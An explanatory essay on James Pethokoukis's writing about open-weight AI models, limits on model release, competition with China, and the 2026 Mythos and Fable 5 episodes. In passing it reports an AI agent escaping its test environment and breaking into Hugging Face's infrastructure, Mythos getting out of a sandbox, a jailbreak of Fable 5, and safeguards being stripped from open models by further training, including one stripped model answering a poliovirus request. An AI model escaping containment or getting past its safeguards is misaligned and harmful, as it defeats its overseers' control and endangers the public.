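# James Pethokoukis on open-source AI models and limits on model release

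## Pethokoukis, open-weight models and the ways to limit a release

James Pethokoukis is an American writer on economic policy. He writes mainly about why economic growth in the United States slowed after the early 1970s and what might speed it up again. Since at least 2021, he has written about artificial intelligence as a possible way to do so. By 2026 he was also writing about whether the government should have a say over the release of powerful AI models, a narrower and more contested question. Part of that dispute concerns open models, which anyone can download and keep. A rule that is only a nuisance for a company running its model on its own servers may be impossible to follow for a company that gives its model away, so open models and limits on release are best discussed together.

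Pethokoukis is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative-leaning think tank in Washington. He holds the DeWitt Wallace Chair there, edits the AEIdeas blog and hosts the podcast Political Economy. The Breakthrough Institute's profile *James Pethokoukis* lists earlier posts as Washington columnist for Reuters Breakingviews and business editor of US News & World Report.

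Pethokoukis has published much of his writing on AI in "Faster, Please!", his Substack newsletter. Personal Learnings' *Faster, Please!*, a reader's index, covers 402 issues, which include essays, short written interviews, podcast conversations with transcripts, and a weekly review. Many of the essays are open only to paying subscribers after the first few paragraphs. In the interviews, a guest's opinion is easy to mistake for the host's. For example, it was the guest Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, who defended open-source AI on the podcast in November 2024. Guest and host can also differ in tone. In an interview in a March 2023 issue, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation called fears about AI "out-of-control". In his own essay in the same issue, *No to the AI Pause* (2023), Pethokoukis took those fears at face value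 and mentioned that he is not an AI technologist.

### Up Wing, Down Wing and the burden of proof

Pethokoukis set out his general view in *The Conservative Futurist: How to Create the Sci-Fi World We Were Promised* (2023). The book is about what he calls the Great Downshift, the slowdown in productivity and technical progress that began around 1972. He allows for several causes, some of them nobody's fault, such as the exhaustion of the easiest inventions, but he considers part of the damage self-inflicted. *Accelerating to Where?*, a review in The New Atlantis, quotes his list of things that regulation made hard to build: nuclear reactors, high-speed rail, supersonic aircraft, and housing in productive cities. He wants less regulation, but also more public money for research and infrastructure.

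Pethokoukis divides people into Up Wing and Down Wing instead of left and right, and he finds both types in both parties. The futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, known as FM-2030, coined "Up Wing" in the 1970s. Pethokoukis borrowed the word but traces his own version to Herman Kahn, a Cold War nuclear strategist who later made optimistic forecasts of abundance. *Forget about Left Wing and Right Wing* (2022), another newsletter essay, explains the terms at length. An Up Wing society has "a firm belief that tomorrow can be better than today", and it tolerates uncomfortable change for the sake of fast growth through science, invention and enterprise. Down Wingers accept stagnation as normal. They expect any gains from faster growth to go to Silicon Valley billionaires, and they cannot imagine what jobs will replace the ones robots take.

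The book's definition of Down Wing thinking bears more directly on the question of permission. *Building the Future the Past Promised*, a review in The Daily Economy, quotes the book as saying that Down Wing thinking "eschews risk, especially from innovation, unless possible threats" to daily life and the environment are well understood. Pethokoukis links this condition to the precautionary principle, which he defines as the rule that "significant activities should not proceed until threats of damage are fully understood". Against it he sets a "proactionary principle" of going ahead, treating uncertainty as an opportunity, and facing the problems head-on.

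Another reviewer, in The Dispatch's *Standing Beside History, Yelling 'Go!'*, quotes Pethokoukis on who has to prove their case: "The burden of proof is on the defender of stasis." A system of advance permission instead puts the burden on the developer, who must show that a product is safe enough before anyone may have it. While the evidence is unclear, the developer cannot release it. Someone who holds Pethokoukis' principle will dislike such a system before knowing what the product is.

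In *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! essay from January 2025, Pethokoukis makes a practical argument about foresight. He cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that people who must know how everything will turn out before they act can never act. Pethokoukis adds that rich, technically advanced countries can solve problems as they arise. He also cites a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Philip Trammell of Stanford, who modelled how the speed of progress affects the risk of human extinction. They found that going faster is often safer in the long run, because a fast-moving society spends less time at each dangerous stage and a richer one spends more on safety. Pethokoukis illustrates this with a path of ten steps to safe AI, which he says is better completed in five years than in twenty.

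The illustration works if danger builds up by the year. If the danger comes from each step instead, because each new model gives new abilities to whoever obtains it, then walking faster doesn't reduce the danger and leaves less time to prepare. Pethokoukis reports a dissenting view by the economist Chad Jones, who calculates that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about AI unless it also lengthens lives. Pethokoukis's own conclusion is milder than the essay's title. He prefers targeted regulation to a general slowdown, which leaves room for quite a few rules.

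Pethokoukis distrusts temporary pauses most. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most advanced AI systems. He feared that the precautionary principle was implicit in the request and would "one day push for a permanent pause". He asked what would have been lost if mRNA vaccine research had been paused in the late 2010s, or atomic research in the 1930s. The atomic example is an odd one for extending the argument from research to release, because the US government built the bomb in secret.

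By 2026 Pethokoukis was criticizing the very idea of requiring permission. In May he published *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026). In August, in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (2026), he called the professional activist class "Down Wing through and through" and accused the "AI safety establishment" of already printing the permission slips. This may describe the motives of some campaigners, but it doesn't address the concerns of a safety researcher who likes economic growth and still wants one particular model tested.

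In *Can we be optimistic about America's future?*, Riskgaming podcast host Danny Crichton brought up lead poisoning, a harm nobody wants back, and asked Pethokoukis where to draw the line between risks worth taking and risks worth regulating. Pethokoukis replied that people have to see benefits large enough to make the disruption worthwhile. He explained how to win support for risk but did not say where to draw the line.

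Being Up Wing also doesn't settle whether a company should give its model away. In the January 2025 essay, Pethokoukis relays without objection Aschenbrenner's call for tighter security to stop China from stealing American breakthroughs, and OpenAI's call to keep American AI capabilities from adversaries. Both are hard to reconcile with posting a leading model on the internet.

Pethokoukis's view of accidents is also hard to apply to open-weight models. His essay *How AI anxiety threatens a new age of progress* contrasts a Down Wing country, which retreats after a mishap as America retreated from nuclear power after Three Mile Island in 1979, with an Up Wing country, which treats the mishap as "feedback" and keeps building. But feedback helps only if somebody can act on it. An operator can shut down a reactor, and engineers can redesign it. The developer of an AI model can do much less once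 the model has been published.

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially an enormous collection of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these weights until the system predicts text well. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to dials. The weights hold much of what the model has learned, so anyone who has them and enough hardware effectively has the model.

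The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on private servers, and customers use the model through an app or an online service. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Strictly, the developer of an "open-source" model also releases code and enough information about the training for outsiders to study how the model was made. Researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much of the training process that must include. People commonly call open-weight models "open source" too, including the ones that made the subject famous, such as Llama, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3.

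The legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma find even this division too coarse. *Untangling AI Openness* breaks an AI system into eight components, including computing hardware, training data, system prompts and human labour, each of which can be more or less open. They complain that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan roughly equates "open source" with "open weight". They have a point about accuracy, but the weights matter most for limits on release.

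An insurance company that wants help with claims, for example, can download an open-weight model as a set of files and copy them to its own machines. Its engineers then train the model further on several years of the company's claim letters, which changes some of the weights, and save the result as a new model. Because the model runs in the company's own building, staff can use it without customer files leaving the premises. It also keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind about the release.

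Real companies want this for much the same reasons. According to the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, open models, some of them Chinese, now handle about a quarter of AI use at the telephone company AT&T. AT&T expects that share to reach 80 percent and says they have lowered its costs and given it more control over its data.

The developer has lost most of its control over the insurer's copy. It can delete the download page, but it cannot withdraw files already on other people's disks. It also cannot monitor use, because the insurer's questions never reach it. The developer of a closed model sees the requests sent to its servers and can suspend a customer who seems to be planning an attack. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in the open model, the developer can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

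Safeguards can also be removed once a model's weights are public. A closed developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests and place filters around it on the server. Someone who runs an open model at home can leave out the filters. They can also weaken or remove the model's training to refuse through further training, the same technique that taught the insurer's model about claims. Semafor wrote in July 2026 that open models "can be stripped of any guardrails", and that includes any propaganda the Chinese government has required. Nobel and colleagues add that developers cannot patch "proliferating copies" or prevent harmful uses after the weights are released.

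Defenders sometimes benefit when a model lacks safeguards. In 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. As the American Action Forum recounts, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with a proprietary model, but the model's guardrails blocked the analysis. It then ran an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai on its own machines and finished the analysis without sending sensitive data elsewhere. This is one case, and an attacker would have the same freedom, but it shows that a closed developer's safeguards can block legitimate defensive work.

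When a developer publishes a model's weights, some of the control it gives up passes to hosting companies. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so even at one byte each the files come to nearly three terabytes, and few users own hardware that can run it. Most will rent access from a host. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that he expected large hosts such as Databricks to offer the model. Hosts can watch for abuse, close accounts and comply with court orders. However, a group that can afford its own hardware can run the model outside the control of both the developer and the hosts.

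### The kinds of release limit

A release limit is any rule, order or request that stops, delays or narrows the distribution of a model. There are five main kinds, and some fit open weights better than others.

- Pre-release approval: a developer needs government permission before releasing a model, much as a drug company needs the Food and Drug Administration's. This can cover open weights, but only until the moment of publication. The FDA can still get a bad drug off the shelves, and no agency can do that with weights.
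- Voluntary government testing: a developer lets government specialists examine a model before release. This works for open and closed models alike. Officials can also test a published model without asking anyone, though a bad result then comes too late for a recall.
- Export orders: a government forbids a developer to supply a model to certain countries or foreigners. These presuppose a developer who controls access and can turn customers away. Posting weights on the internet supplies everyone at once, so for an open model the order amounts to a ban on publication.
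- Bans on foreign models: a government forbids its own agencies or companies to use a model from abroad. These bind users and hosts, so they can apply to open weights even when the developer is out of reach.
- Developer liability: the law makes a developer pay for harm, or punishes it for neglecting a duty. A duty to test before publication suits any model. A duty to monitor or repair the model afterwards presupposes control.

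In the second half of 2026, the Trump administration was considering whether to ban Chinese open models by putting the laboratories that make them on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. According to the American Action Forum, this would cut off American access to the laboratories' technology without a licence. Such a ban would work on AT&T, which has legal and reputational reasons to comply, but would do little to stop a criminal who already has the files. It is therefore a better tool for reducing commercial dependence on China than for preventing misuse, and arguments for a ban that fail to distinguish between these aims deserve suspicion.

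Liability and safety duties can rule out open release even if the law never mentions it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety certifications and imposed continuing obligations after release. Nobel and colleagues judge that the most capable open-weight models could not have met these requirements, because the developer no longer controls the copies. They contrast this with ordinary open-source software, where governments restricted narrow categories of code, such as strong encryption, but never came close to outlawing open publication itself.

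This makes open weights the difficult case for Pethokoukis, who would rather allow a technology's release and deal with problems as they arise. The developer of a closed model can handle many of those problems by changing the model or cutting off abusers. With an open model, that work falls to the police, hosting companies and whoever maintains the systems under attack. A government that wants to act on the model itself has to do so before publication, which is when Pethokoukis least wants it to have a veto.

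## Llama, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: openness, competition and China

Meta's Llama in 2023, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 did the most to bring open-weight models to public attention. Pethokoukis seems to have said little about Llama. He treated openness mostly as a side issue, welcoming R1 because it was cheap and using Kimi K3 mainly to argue against limits on building data centres in the United States.

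### Llama

Meta launched the Llama family in February 2023 and, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), used openness to set itself apart from rivals that sold controlled access to their models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute brought up Llama as a guest on Pethokoukis's podcast in May 2024. In *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*, he said Meta had held the record for the largest open model for only two months before the government of the United Arab Emirates released Falcon 180B, which was two and a half times the size. Thierer concluded that other countries would race ahead if America hobbled its own companies. Pethokoukis next asked which businesses and investors had calmed Congress down.

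Pethokoukis has come closest to a verdict on Meta's strategy in how he sorts headlines. His weekly review divides the news into Up Wing, Down Wing and "Which Wing", the last apparently for items that could go either way. In August 2026, Meta returned to open models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay asking the government to remove hurdles for American ones. In *FP! Week In Review #45*, Pethokoukis filed a story about the essay under Up Wing. He put one about Meta's return to open models under Which Wing, along with a Wall Street Journal piece headlined "Unregulated Open-Weight AI Is an Invitation to Disaster". These placements are thin evidence of his views, but a committed champion of open weights would probably have sorted the stories differently.

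### DeepSeek R1 and the Jevons paradox

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, alarmed investors in January 2025 with a model that performed about as well as the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to make. Nvidia, whose expensive chips American companies were buying in bulk, lost a large part of its market value. In *DeepSeek drama*, an essay of January 28, Pethokoukis (2025) reported the company's claim that it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, for $5.6 million. Nearly all of that went on pre-training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. By comparison, SoftBank and OpenAI had just pledged $500 billion to a data-centre venture called Stargate. Pethokoukis noted that some on Wall Street wanted more clarity about DeepSeek's figures, and that DeepSeek had "open-sourced" R1, which let others build on its cheap methods.

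He argued that cheaper AI would raise total spending on AI, citing the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a Victorian economist, observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many more uses for steam.

Suppose a company uses AI to answer its customers' questions. Each answer takes five units of computing at 2 cents a unit, so a million answers cost $100,000. A more efficient model needs one unit per answer, which cuts the price of an answer from 10 cents to 2. If the company buys three million answers, it spends $60,000 and uses less computing than before. If it finds enough new uses to buy ten million, it spends $200,000 and uses twice as much computing as before. At five million answers, its spending and computing use would match the original levels, because each answer costs a fifth as much.

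The Jevons paradox holds only when demand responds very strongly to price, as the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* explains. There is some reason to think that demand for AI does. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training was shrinking about threefold a year well before DeepSeek became famous. Companies still spent more on AI hardware over those years. In August 2026 Pethokoukis still described capital as "pouring in", so his forecast has held up. That doesn't prove that cheaper AI drove the investment, though. Investors may have been paying for the better models they expected, regardless of the price of existing ones.

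A follow-up essay, *What DeepSeek means for faster AI-driven economic growth*, added more economic analysis, mostly from Goldman Sachs. The bank's economists had assumed that American companies would adopt AI widely enough to affect productivity statistics in 2027. They now thought this could happen sooner, because competition and lower costs would help companies build applications faster. They also thought makers of AI hardware might keep a smaller share of the profits. This did not worry Pethokoukis, because GDP measures total production regardless of who receives the money. He concluded that anyone who had expected AI to speed up growth should now be at least as confident, and probably more so.

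The same essay contains evidence that weakens this case. Only 6 percent of companies were using AI regularly, and most of the others were waiting for ready-made products rather than lower prices. Cheaper models would reach those companies only indirectly, through the firms that build the products.

None of this depends on open weights. A closed model at the same price would have the same effect on spending, and DeepSeek could have taught rivals its methods by publishing a technical paper while keeping the weights private. Openness does change who gets the savings. A closed developer that finds a cheaper method can keep its prices the same and take the savings as profit until a competitor catches up. Once the weights are public, any hosting company can offer the model, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running it.

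Pethokoukis came closest to this point when he praised The Economist's line that AI must be "cheap, ubiquitous and out of the control of any one country or company" to transform society. That is a fair description of an open-weight model, but the line is harder to reconcile with what he has written about China.

### If China had been first

In May 2026, while Washington awaited an executive order on AI safety, Pethokoukis (2026) asked readers of *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. The company might have been Alibaba, Tencent or a mysterious start-up called DeepSeek. In this scenario, America has social media, and "Communist China gets 'humanity's last invention.'"

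He had tried out the idea two years earlier in the conversation with Thierer, where he said the news would have been "bigger than Sputnik". He thought Americans would have talked about a massive geopolitical defeat, who was to blame and what to do next, rather than about job losses or *The Terminator*.

Pethokoukis's premises are that Americans would have treated a Chinese lead in AI as a disaster, and that their present worries about AI would have seemed minor by comparison. To draw a policy conclusion from these premises, one must also believe that falling behind now would be as bad as starting behind, and that the rules under discussion could cause the US to fall behind. In his title, Pethokoukis concludes only that concern about China should *influence* policy.

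The first premise is plausible. R1 only came close to the American models, yet it caused Nvidia's shares to fall sharply and prompted Senator Josh Hawley to seek an end to American collaboration with China on AI. But Pethokoukis didn't treat R1 as a disaster. He titled part of his follow-up essay "The DeepSeek dividend" and relayed Goldman's view that a credible foreign competitor could raise productivity around the world.

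The second premise concerns how Americans would have felt in a panic, which is weak evidence of whether their worries about AI are sound. A panic also wouldn't necessarily lead to lighter rules. After the real Sputnik launch, Congress mostly responded by spending money on NASA and science education.

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that a race does not justify dropping safeguards, because a lead in AI lasts only months and an unsafe system endangers the country that built it as well as its rival. Pethokoukis could accept this argument for safeguards that cause little delay. The disagreement is over those that cause months of delay, and the thought experiment does not help resolve it because it includes no estimate of how much delay any particular rule would cause.

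In *FP! Week In Review #43* (August 2026), he also listed competition with China among five reasons he was deeply sceptical that government would do much to delay AI. That prediction may well be right, but it is a different claim from saying that government shouldn't do much to delay it.

Chinese laboratories can also obtain published American weights, which is a problem for anyone who fears that China will develop advanced AI first. Defenders of open models can answer that adoption abroad matters too. Ryan Fedasiuk, an AEI fellow whom Pethokoukis interviewed for *FP! Week In Review #46*, separates the race to build the most capable model from the contest over whose models the rest of the world uses. Fedasiuk says that countries wanting permissive licences have so far turned to Chinese open models, which also don't collect data as American online services do. Publishing American weights would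 help the United States compete for those users, even if it weakened the American position in the race for capability. Pethokoukis's counterfactual is about who develops advanced AI first, so it supports OpenAI's business approach more than Meta's.

His sorting of headlines shows the same uncertainty about whether Chinese progress counts as progress. He divides news into Up Wing and Down Wing lists, which he introduces as "pro-progress and anti-progress" news. In *FP! Week In Review #38* (June 27, 2026), he filed "China is having another AI moment" under Down Wing, along with stories about DeepSeek's hiring spree and China's hopes of a come-from-behind victory. A hiring spree at an AI laboratory is hard to call anti-progress unless the laboratory's nationality matters. By August he had filed a story about the people behind China's "surprising AI leap" under Up Wing.

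### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese start-up, announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the model might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top the Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of how well models write code for websites.

Pethokoukis responded within days in an essay called *Down with American data centers! Up with Chinese AI!*, which he summarized in *FP! Week In Review #41*. He was less enthusiastic about the model than many headline writers, writing that the best American models still led on broader measures and that Kimi was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the previous month. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from an earlier range of six to nine.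 Pethokoukis did not declare another DeepSeek moment. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Kimi K3* that many commentators badly want one and have motives for announcing it.

New York had just imposed a one-year moratorium on very large new data centres. Pethokoukis predicted that this kind of opposition would make building slower and more expensive, to the "great delight" of Chinese AI companies and the Chinese Communist Party. He called it evidence that Down Wingers would not retreat easily.

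Moonshot's progress is a poor argument for building more American data centres. Fedasiuk estimates that American companies make about 20 times as much AI computing hardware as Chinese ones. Moonshot got close to the frontier anyway, so a shortage of American data centres can't explain how it caught up. Building more would help American companies serve their customers, and would also help Americans who want to run Kimi.

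David Sacks, President Trump's outgoing AI adviser, criticised both data-centre bans and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Current and former officials then argued publicly about the significance of Kimi K3. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official called OpenAI's Dean Ball a "supreme idiot" for disputing Sacks's criticisms.

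According to Semafor, the government was asking American companies to keep new models off the market for about a month while it vetted them. If the American lead is three to five months, a month is between a fifth and a third of it, so Sacks had a point about time. But Semafor also reports that Chinese firms allegedly keep up by "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. They can't do that until they can query a model, so a delay would slow them too. How much the lead would shrink depends on how far Chinese progress relies on distillation.

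### Restriction, exemption and misuse

Some administration officials suggested retaliating for the alleged distillation with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Twenty-five companies and organizations replied on July 24 with a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

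The signatories argue that open weights create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as between model developers, and that customers who hold the weights aren't locked into one supplier. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that the law should deal with outright misappropriation. Many of them stand to gain from openness. Nvidia, for example, can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Microsoft can rent out the servers. Still, the competition argument is a good one, and Pethokoukis's follow-up essay on DeepSeek barely touched on this part of the case for openness.

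The campaign seems to have won more than it needed. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the administration's new voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because of lobbying by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to excuse them from testing. One example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. An outside tester's mistake let it onto the internet during a security test, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt that version from the same rigorous testing because its weights will be public. MacCarthy is right, and the exemption looks even odder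 given that nobody can take back weights once they are published.

Safety advocates worry most about people who remove a model's safeguards, which in some cases takes only minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked, so the example shows only that the model no longer refused.

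Opponents of testing sometimes argue that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless if criminals will strip them out. MacCarthy replies that people can strip closed models too, through further training or distillation. That is true but not a very strong reply, since a closed developer can still turn away a suspicious customer. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards already removed, so that reviewers learn before release whether it can give serious help with a pathogen. If it can't, losing the safeguards matters much less.

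The letter's signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model to investigate its own break-in supports this point. The signatories add that outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, while a closed model may fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

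The signatories' comparison with open-source software holds only in part, however. Most users of a program want its security flaws fixed, but someone misusing a model has no reason to install a safer version. The argument also works better for computer security than for biology. A company can use the same model as its attackers to find and fix its own weaknesses first, but a hospital has no similar way to prepare for a new virus.

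It is unclear whether a ban on a dangerous open model could work. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that most people would still need a site such as Hugging Face or a large cloud company, both of which American law can reach, and that cooperation with China would have to deal with the rest. For a model as large as Kimi K3, this argument is convincing about amateurs but much less so about a foreign government.

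In an interview published the same week as his Kimi essay, Pethokoukis discussed a ban on open-weight models with Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis. Mallaby called stopping them "a no-brainer", because a criminal group could get hold of one and nobody could switch it off. He proposed testing before release, continuing supervision of the big laboratories, and a nonproliferation deal with China. He said data centres give governments a choke point because officials know where they are.

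Pethokoukis doubted that much of this could happen within 18 months. He pointed out that North Korea has nuclear weapons despite all the choke points in building them, and wondered whether it would end up with a superintelligent model "just like everybody else". Mallaby replied that nonproliferation had worked for about 20 years, which was better than nothing. Pethokoukis questioned whether a ban was practical, but did not say whether he would want one that worked or what he would do about the criminal group.

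A month later he asked Fedasiuk whether viewing AI "too much through a security lens" risked producing locked-down models that fewer people could use. He added that he might not have asked this four months earlier. It is a good question, but he takes a security view himself when he argues, in discussing China, that Washington should judge AI policy partly by its effect on national power. An official who takes that advice seriously will eventually ask why American companies should be free to publish their best models.

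## Mythos and Fable 5: government approval before release and the risk of misuse

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to offer to the public. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the company said Mythos could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as read a hospital's patient files. Anthropic reported that Mythos found vulnerabilities in all operating systems and all web browsers, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. In one test, Anthropic asked the model to try to get out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and it got out and emailed one of its developers to tell him.

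These are a developer's claims about its own product, and calling a model dangerous also makes it sound impressive. But Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It found that an attacker with little skill could use them to carry out extensive cyberattacks, according to the Civitas Institute. OpenAI also withheld general access to its model.

Mythos is a closed model, so Anthropic could choose its customers. By May the government was also choosing who could use it. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the Commerce Department was deciding who got access while fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Congressman Sam Liccardo (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon had purged Anthropic's model from its computers while the National Security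 Agency installed it on classified networks.

### The report card

In his "report card" essay of May 8, Pethokoukis wrote that whether Anthropic had overstated Mythos's abilities was "unimportant" for public policy, because the model had already changed the political debate. He cited Wall Street Journal reporting that Mythos had rattled Vice President Vance, who had summoned the heads of the AI companies to discuss how small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities could defend themselves. The administration had promised to remove obstacles to AI but was now considering formal oversight, perhaps an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's. Pethokoukis responded "Yikes" to that idea.

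He is right about the politics, but the choice of policy depends heavily on whether Anthropic's claims were true. If they were, each week of limited access gave banks and hospitals time to fix their systems, but if Anthropic exaggerated, holding Mythos back delayed useful work for little benefit. Pethokoukis says in his subtitle that Mythos didn't change "the right answer", so his answer has to work even if the model was as capable as Anthropic said.

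It is hard to judge whether it would. In the free part of the essay, which ends with the FDA, Pethokoukis doesn't say what a developer would have to report, who would check it, or what would happen after a bad result. The last omission is the most serious. If bad marks keep a model off the market, the report card is a requirement for approval before release. Otherwise it is a disclosure rule, and customers, insurers and courts have to penalize developers with bad marks.

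A national disclosure rule would not be very new. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. Developers would like a national rule because it could replace three sets of paperwork with one, but it is not clear that it would do more to protect water utilities than the state laws do.

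The FDA comparison has weaknesses. Another article from Pethokoukis's think tank, AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, objects that AI models are not drugs. A drug company tests one substance against one disease and counts the patients who recover, but a model has no fixed list of uses, so an examiner must guess what people will try. Examiners also have an incentive to be overcautious, because everyone can see the harm from a dangerous product that an agency approved, while people who would have benefited from a delayed one may never know it. Pethokoukis seems to share this worry about the FDA itself. In *FP! Week In Review #37*, he listed under "Up Wing" a story about the reversal of an FDA decision against a gene therapy.

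Still, these objections are stronger against a broad system that covers every model and use than against testing whether the few most capable models can help an amateur hack into a hospital's computers.

### The executive order and the Fable 5 shutdown

According to Liccardo, the administration floated a plan to ban the release of models it deemed unsafe, then quickly backtracked. On May 21 it announced a delay to its executive order on AI. *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026), a June 1 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, praised President Trump for declining to sign the proposed text.

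He signed an order soon afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives its title as Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Pethokoukis described the government as seeking access to new models before launch. The resulting review is voluntary and, MacCarthy reported, apparently excludes open-weight models.

Formally, a voluntary test is very different from FDA approval because a company can refuse it, but a company may hesitate to refuse a government that can hurt it in other ways. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, another AEI publication, Will Rinehart (2026) wrote that developers used to train, test and freely deploy their models, but that "an ad hoc licensing regime" was replacing that freedom.

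Government control over access to models could be ad hoc. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to a Reuters report quoted by West Coast Stat Views (2026), the order cited national security, and Anthropic said it had received no specific details. Both models were closed, so the company could comply by disabling them for everyone, including Americans. It probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Pethokoukis, citing Politico, wrote that Anthropic pulled the models within ninety minutes of hearing from the government.

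Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, describes them as the same model, with "aggressive" guardrails added to Fable 5 against biological and cyber misuse. The White House later said someone had "jailbroken" the model, according to a Washington Post headline that Pethokoukis listed on June 27. Jailbreaking means tricking a model into ignoring its guardrails. If a jailbreak removed all of Fable 5's guardrails, anyone using the jailbreak would have had something close to Mythos. That would have been a serious reason for the government to act, though it did not give Anthropic that reason at the time.

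Pethokoukis's response, an essay called *The long-term impact of L'affaire Anthropic*, was gloomier than his May essay. In his summary of it, he wrote that supporters of light regulation had spent three years betting that Washington would mostly agree with them, and that the bet "now looks shaky". He listed earlier interventions, including a ban on federal agencies' use of Anthropic's models, the company's designation as a "supply chain risk", and Trump's suggestion that the government take equity stakes in AI developers. He concluded that an "FDA for AI" "no longer seems far-fetched".

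He also relayed two objections from technology policy analysts, who argued that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers and pushed customers towards Chinese models with no kill switch. The first objection depends on what attackers can use instead. If Fable 5 was well ahead of every alternative, the ban took the best tool away from both sides, and attackers could not simply replace it. Attackers gained better substitutes as Chinese open models caught up, which they were doing within months. The second objection is stronger. By cutting off foreign companies' AI service in ninety minutes, with no explanation, Washington gave them an excellent reason to switch from closed models to open ones they can keep on their own machines.

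None of this is an argument against a proper approval system, however. The Fable 5 order came after release, without a published standard or a stated reason. The FDA, by contrast, tells drug companies what evidence it wants and explains its refusals to them. Someone angry about the shutdown could reasonably ask for more formal rules.

The restrictions eased within weeks. Pethokoukis's June 27 news list included reports that the administration had rolled back part of the ban and that Fable 5 was on track to return soon. By December, its successor, Fable 5.2, was among the strongest models available to the public.

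Pethokoukis put both reports under Up Wing. He put three stories about government limits on releases under Down Wing, including one about a request that OpenAI restrict its next model. These placements show only which way he leans. But he put a story about officials pressing Meta to agree to AI reviews under "Which Wing". He may object less to government testing than to government control over who gets a model, which would fit a preference for reporting on models over requiring permission to release them.

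### Safety campaigners and a slowdown

By August, Pethokoukis was also writing about the people who wanted limits. In his August 1 essay on AI as America's new frontier, he distinguished ordinary opponents of data centres, who worry about power, land and water, from professional activists. He argued that the "constellation of interests" that once presented climate change as humanity's ultimate challenge, and demanded social upheaval to prevent extinction, was now saying the same about AI. He wrote that data centres give the activists a convenient way to attack technological progress itself.

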